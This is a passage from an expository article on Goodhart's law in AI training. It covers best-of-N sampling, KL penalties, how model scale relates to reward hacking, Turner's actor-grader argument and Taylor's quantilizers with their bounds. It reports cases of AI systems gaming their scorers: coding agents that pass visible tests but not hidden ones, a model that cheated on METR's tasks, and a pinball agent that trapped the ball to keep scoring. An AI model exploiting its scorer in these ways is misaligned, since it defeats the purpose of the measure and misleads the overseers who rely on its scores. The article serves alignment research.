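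A penalty can also do harm. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way*, training without a strong penalty reduced hacking and reached 97.8 per cent accuracy. Training with a stronger penalty did not reduce hacking, and accuracy fell to 82.1 per cent. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model's mixture of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if training would otherwise lead to a worse mixture.

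### Where the peak lies

Best-of-N, PPO and direct alignment algorithms can all make G rise and then fall, so this pattern doesn't depend on one learning algorithm. The peak's position varies widely. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-N began to do worse once N exceeded 16, a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats. In Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, best-of-N with a different reward model still answered more than 70 per cent of questions correctly at N = 512.

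An optimizer can also avoid the fall with the same proxy and base policy, as Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampler does. When they drew more samples on school mathematics questions, best-of-N kept finding answers with a higher value of the proxy M, but M stopped rising beyond a certain point with the pessimistic sampler.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on visit counts, which had a similar effect, including in an epidemic simulator and in language model training. In the small simulated environments of Karwowski and colleagues, G usually didn't fall at all.

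### Whether stronger models exploit a scorer more

Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but G peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between M and G was nearly the same. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks often did worse, and newer results are mixed.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on visible tests and on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, so M was about equal, but stronger agents did better on the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less hacking in larger models, in this case models that handle images and text. Even with an improved reward, the rate was 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters. But *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic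 Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show some ability to predict what the evaluator would accept.

These findings may be compatible, because capability helps with both honest work and exploitation. If the honest solution is hard and a shortcut is easy, weaker models gain more from the shortcut. If the exploit is hard, as with stopping on the ramp, only stronger agents find it. The coding benchmark can't separate these effects because its models differ in much more than capability.

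Very capable systems still exploit scorers. In a June 2026 post, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR doesn't consider these figures robust. This evidence concerns one model and doesn't come from a controlled comparison of optimizers.

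## Whether theorems about exact maximizers apply to limited learners

None of the systems in these experiments was an exact maximizer. Some stopped after a fixed number of samples or training steps, and others improved a policy through small local changes. After training, a neural network mostly produces the behavior that training made likely. Whether a theorem applies to such a learner depends on how the theorem models the optimizer.

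| What stands in for the optimizer | Learner that stops early | Learner that searches locally | Learner that follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any push towards a higher M (noisy scores, acting on the measure) | Applies, though noise does less damage | Applies | Applies to whatever selected the habits |
| Existence of a harmful change (hackable proxies) | May stop before making the change | Usually has a harmful small step nearby, but may not take it | Some change of habits would raise M and lower G |
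| An exact maximizer (information in a safe objective) | Doesn't apply | Applies if the search finds the highest M of all | Applies if the habits happen to maximize M |
| A limit (heavy-tailed errors, omitted attributes) | Harm may begin before or after it stops | Applies if the search reaches the extremes in the way the theorem assumes | Applies if selection of habits reaches those extremes |
| A budget (best-of-N, limits on divergence) | Bounds hold if the final policy is within the budget | Same | Same |
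| A path (the angle between two rewards) | Can use the stopping rule | Applies if the search climbs as steeply as possible | Only the test for a harmful step applies |

The budget row covers bounds on how badly any policy within the budget can do. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about huge rewards at a small KL divergence differs from these bounds because it shows only that some policy within the budget behaves badly. It doesn't show that a learner would find that policy.

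The result on noisy scores covers at least one kind of local search, a hill climber that always moves to the neighbouring option with the highest M and stops when no neighbour is better. Raising one option's M can attract the climber to that option or keep it there, but can't drive it away. The search therefore meets the earlier condition on selection rules, so if errors are unbiased and independent, M overstates G on average at the final option. Independence is less plausible here than for random draws, though, because neighbouring options often share errors.

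### Why the results might transfer

A limit theorem also applies to finite optimizers. If the average of G returns to its baseline as the threshold on M rises, then for any margin there is a finite threshold beyond which the average stays within that margin of the baseline. A learner that keeps getting stronger in the way the theorem describes will eventually pass that threshold. Neth thinks this matters especially for AI, because developers already apply a lot of optimization pressure and will probably apply more as computing power grows. He accepts that his results concern the long run, but thinks it is foolish to hope that we never reach it.

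Selection can also raise M when nobody is searching for a higher M. Suppose one teacher in 100 drills the class on past papers out of habit, which raises the class's marks by 20 per cent. Each year, every teacher copies the method of a colleague, picked with probability proportional to the marks of that colleague's class. The ratio of drillers to other teachers then grows by a factor of 1.2 a year. About half the teachers drill after 25 years and about 99 per cent after 50, although none of them has to work out why drilling raises marks.

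### Why they might not

In the same example, the endpoint is a poor guide to timing. If drilling makes marks only 2 per cent higher, it takes 232 years to spread to half the teachers. If nobody drills at the start, copying never produces a driller. Drilling has the highest M in all three cases, so a theorem about exact maximizers gives the same result for each.

An existence theorem similarly doesn't show that a learner will encounter the harmful change or have a reason to make it. Conclusions about exact maximizers can also fail to hold for learners that only come close to the maximum. In the earlier two-attribute example with a lower bound of −10, an efficient optimizer did most of the damage after reaching 99 per cent of the highest M.

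### How gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law

A local learner may never reach the region where the proxy fails, or may reach it sooner than random sampling would. Garrabrant was unsure which to expect. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* recounts that he had thought of n bits of optimization as drawing 2ⁿ options at random and keeping the one with the highest M, but doubted that this was a good model of most optimization.

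He proposed an experiment with two sets of options, one from random sampling and the other from random sampling followed by local search on M. The experiment would compare the average G of options from the two sets that have nearly the same M.

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen compared local search with random sampling using small neural networks. One network with ten inputs served as G, and a second, trained on 50 examples of G's values, served as the proxy M. They drew a million random points and moved each one uphill on M for 50 steps. At the same M, the moved points had a lower G than the random points. But when they trained the second network to match the slope of G instead of its value, the moved points had a higher G. So local search can be more or less harmful than sampling, depending on which features of G the proxy reproduces.

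As a check, they also took the best of 100 random points, and the difference disappeared, as we should expect. A sampler that selects only on M can't favour a low or a high G among options with the same M, so E[G | M = m] is the same for every such sampler. A climber's average G at each value of M depends on the mix of routes it took there, so it needs to be worked out separately, and the theorems about thresholds on M don't provide it.

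Some replies to Garrabrant suggested reasons for optimism. One looked at slopes. Write ∇G for the direction and steepness of G's slope at a point, and likewise for the error. Because M = G + ξ, a small step up M's slope changes G at a rate proportional to

|∇G|² + ∇G · ∇ξ.

If the error's slope is unrelated to G's, the second term averages zero, and climbing M raises G on average. But the slopes can't stay unrelated all the way up, because at a smooth peak of M, away from any boundary, M's slope is zero, so the error's slope must be equal and opposite to G's. Near the top, the two slopes are closely related even if they were unrelated at the start.

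According to the same reply, the shape of the peaks matters. Suppose M agrees with G everywhere except on one spike, where G is 0. M reaches 1 at the tip of the spike but never exceeds 0.9 off the spike. A climber that starts at a random option ends on the spike if that option is on the slopes leading up to it. A sampler ends there if any of its draws lands on the part of the spike where M exceeds 0.9. It might also end there if it finds no good option elsewhere, but we ignore that case here.

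| Shape of the spike | Share of options on its slopes | Share above 0.9 | Climber ends there | Best of 1,000 ends there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow base | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| Broad base | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.1% |

A designer who checked only the highest-scoring of 1,000 random draws would probably miss the problem with the broad spike, but gradient descent would climb to the spike's tip half the time.

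Another commenter thought the difference might only reflect how strongly each method optimizes. Local search produces plans with a very high M, while sampling until a plan is acceptable produces one that barely passes, so comparing them after similar amounts of computation would pit a strong optimizer against a weak one. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen avoided this problem by comparing the methods at equal M, and they still found a difference.

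Manheim's series warns against measuring optimization strength by effort. Sampling more random points means more optimization, but a long gradient descent run may only mean that the search is inefficient. He suggests looking instead for values of M far above those in most of the space, or for extreme inputs.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, applied the question to ordinary supervised learning, where M is performance on the training data and G is performance on new data. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between them for every function a network could represent. For typical networks, these bounds require far more data than training needs in practice. Kosoy pointed to a proof that a fairly realistic form of gradient descent on a three-layer network learns a narrower class of smoother functions. This precedent suggests that a bound that ignores the algorithm can be correct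 and still poorly predict what gradient descent will do.

### Whether trained systems aim at their score

Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, has a different reason to doubt that the theorems transfer. He thinks trained systems don't have to aim for the highest possible score. Some proposals for safe AI combine an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which scores them. An actor that aims for the highest possible grade has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner is about 95 per cent confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. But he regards an actor with that aim as a special and unwise design.

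He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about hard work, or about whatever she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, the child gains by deceiving her. A child who cares about hard work might walk away from friends who are discussing a video game, because he expects the conversation to distract him in class. This child compares a few plans and picks a good one, but never looks for the plan that would score highest.

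Training an agent with rewards doesn't have to make it seek reward. On Turner's account, rewards shape the computations that lead an agent to act, and the resulting agent may care about something else. If so, a theorem about agents that maximize a measure M describes a design that developers can avoid.

One correspondent objected that maximizing a grade is sometimes safe. For example, a grader could give 1 to the plan of sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim about the danger to cases where we want the agent to find a good plan that we couldn't have specified ourselves.

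A more serious reply is that training may select for systems that aim at reward. Commenting on a related argument, another researcher agreed that policies from reinforcement learning probably don't purely optimize anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures Turner described. If a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded earns at least as much reward as trying to do the task. Where it earns more, further training favours the system that aims at reward. This depends on training including such situations, and on gradient descent being able to turn a system that tries to do the task into one that aims at reward.

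The child who values hard work also judges it by an imperfect proxy, such as how much information he expects to learn. If he searched hard enough among possible plans, he might find one that satisfies this proxy but isn't much use. Turner accepts that such an agent can still be fooled, but argues that it has no reason to look for misleading plans and that a sensible agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

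Many of the theorems don't depend on how this dispute is settled. A policy's visit counts determine its expected M and G, whether the policy plans ahead or follows habits. If training selects for policies with a high M, results about that selection apply even when no policy represents M internally. Turner's argument therefore rules out the agent's own planning as an optimizer, but not the training process.

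### Imperfect training as a second proxy

Maier and colleagues also deny that trained systems maximize the objective their developers wrote down, but they conclude that this makes Goodhart failures harder to avoid. Of the three errors they describe, approximation and optimization errors leave the objective alone and make training fall short of it. Estimation error changes the objective, because training uses a finite sample of the world. If M′ is the score on that sample, then

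M′ − G = (M′ − M) + (M − G).

Training therefore optimizes a proxy for a proxy. In one example, an image classifier learns to associate leafy backgrounds with insects because they usually appear together in its training photographs. It can then fail on an insect against a different background, even if the objective of labelling insects correctly was exactly what its developers wanted.

We can check the effect on the earlier results with the Gaussian model of noisy scores. Suppose G has variance 1, M's error has variance 0.5, and the sampling error M′ − M adds an independent 0.5. Choosing the best of 1,000 options by M gives an average G of 2.6, and choosing by M′ gives 2.3. A learner that finds only the best of 100 by M′ gets 1.8. In this model, every imperfection lowers the average G.

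When errors have heavy tails, falling short of the maximum can help, as in the earlier power-law example, where the average G peaked at a moderate threshold and then fell. Approximation error can help or hurt, because a small network may be unable to represent an exploit, as with the small networks that never learned to block the motorway ramp, or unable to represent the intended solution. Estimation error adds a second proxy, while the other two errors weaken optimization, which may protect or reduce G.

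Maier and colleagues then apply the results about extreme thresholds. They take the probability distribution over models that a training procedure can produce and condition on the score being in the top share α, with α shrinking to zero. This is exactly what developers do when they repeat a training run many times and keep the highest-scoring model. Longer training doesn't fit this description because it changes the distribution itself, and the experiment with small neural networks showed that climbing and selecting can lead to different values of G at the same M.

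They also suggest that strong Goodhart, where more optimization makes G worse, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves open. This makes a large error possible but doesn't determine how the tails compare. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

The recommended limit could mean stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But if nobody can locate the point where optimization becomes harmful, nobody can tell whether the margin is large enough. A similar worry came up in an online exchange about mild optimization. One participant observed that the optimizer's curse also affects people buying apples at a grocery store, without leading to catastrophe. The other replied that mild optimization only reduces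 the bias, and wouldn't help without a finite bound on the size of the deviation.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) has such a bound. A q-quantilizer starts with a base policy, which might imitate what people usually do, and ranks its actions by expected M. It then picks at random from the top share q, in the base policy's proportions, instead of picking the action with the highest M. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

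Let c(a) be the expected harm from action a that M leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Write π₀ for the base policy and π for the quantilizer. The proof that expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/q takes two lines:

1. π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action, because the quantilizer drops the actions outside the top share q and divides the remaining probabilities by q.
2. Therefore Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a).

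For example, suppose M is standard Gaussian under the base policy, the harm averages 0.01, and G = M − c. The harm is then the error ξ, and we get

| q | Average M | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed average G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base policy) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best, at 1.94, when q is about 0.026. The harm reaches the limits in the table if all of it comes from the top 0.1 per cent of actions, each with a harm of 10.

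A quantilizer is equivalent to conditioning on M exceeding a threshold, where q is the share that clears it. At q = 0.01, this amounts to 6.6 bits of optimization. The theorem on heavy tails describes what can happen as q shrinks to zero, while Taylor's bound applies at any fixed q. To use the bound, the designer doesn't need to know anything about tails or independence, only that the base policy's average harm is small.

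With only that information, all the harm might lie in a single action. If a strategy makes that action t times as likely as the base policy does, its expected harm is t times the base policy's. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, a strategy therefore cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Among strategies that meet this limit, the quantilizer has the highest average M, because it gives as much probability as possible to the top-ranked actions.

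*Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which developers already try to do with KL penalties. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a cap on how much more likely each answer can become, because a few answers can become billions of times as likely while the divergence stays small. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the safe policy.

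The cap also addresses the objection that an agent that only tries to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job for it. MIRI pointed out when it announced Taylor's paper that a quantilizer tends to avoid this if its base policy would very rarely do it. If the base policy would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

### When the base policy is risky or harm accumulates

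The bound is a multiple of the base policy's own risk. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in 100. If the base policy's rate is already one in 100, the bound allows a disaster on every decision.

A quantilizer can increase risk much more over repeated decisions. Suppose a trading program's base policy takes a certain action in 1 per cent of its decisions, and the market crashes only if the program takes that action ten times in a row. If decisions are independent, the base policy has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ of doing so in any given ten decisions. If the action has the highest M, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it every time and causes the crash with certainty. The quantilizer makes the action 100 times as likely in each decision, which makes ten in a row 100¹⁰ times as likely.

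If harms from separate decisions add up, and earlier choices don't affect later ones, total harm stays within 100 times the base policy's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems under an assumption of this kind, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The trading example violates the assumption because the harm comes from the combination of decisions. A designer could quantilize once over complete plans, which restores the factor of 100 for the whole sequence. But the base policy may rarely produce a complete plan that is much better than usual.

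The proof also requires that c is never negative, so M must never underestimate G. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this requirement. If the error averages at most k under the base policy and M never underestimates G by more than b, the quantilizer's average error is at most (k + b)/q − b. With k = b = 0.01 and q = 0.01, this bound is 1.99, compared with 1 when M never underestimates G. If M can underestimate G without limit, large hidden harms and benefits may cancel out under the base policy, and only copying that policy has any guarantee. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base policy or maximizing M outright.

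*When to use quantilization* gives conditions that a real task must meet for the method to be suitable. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator has to be enough. Everything important must appear in either the objective or the demonstrations, and the system must not reduce the frequency of rare, enormous benefits that the objective ignores. M also has to rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. The post leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

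Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In each task, an agent that maximized the proxy exploited it. In a pinball game, it trapped the ball between two bumpers to keep scoring. The quantilizers had a higher G than the maximizers in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the task where the agent controls a hopping robot. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, and even there the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer.

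Best-of-N sampling needs no training. It makes no answer more than N times as likely, so best-of-100 multiplies expected harm by at most 100, the same bound as for a 0.01-quantilizer. With Gaussian scores it reaches an average M of 2.5, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. But many AI systems act through directly trained policies, and nobody can easily check that such training has made no behaviour more than 100 times as likely. In the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, one of the writers said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.
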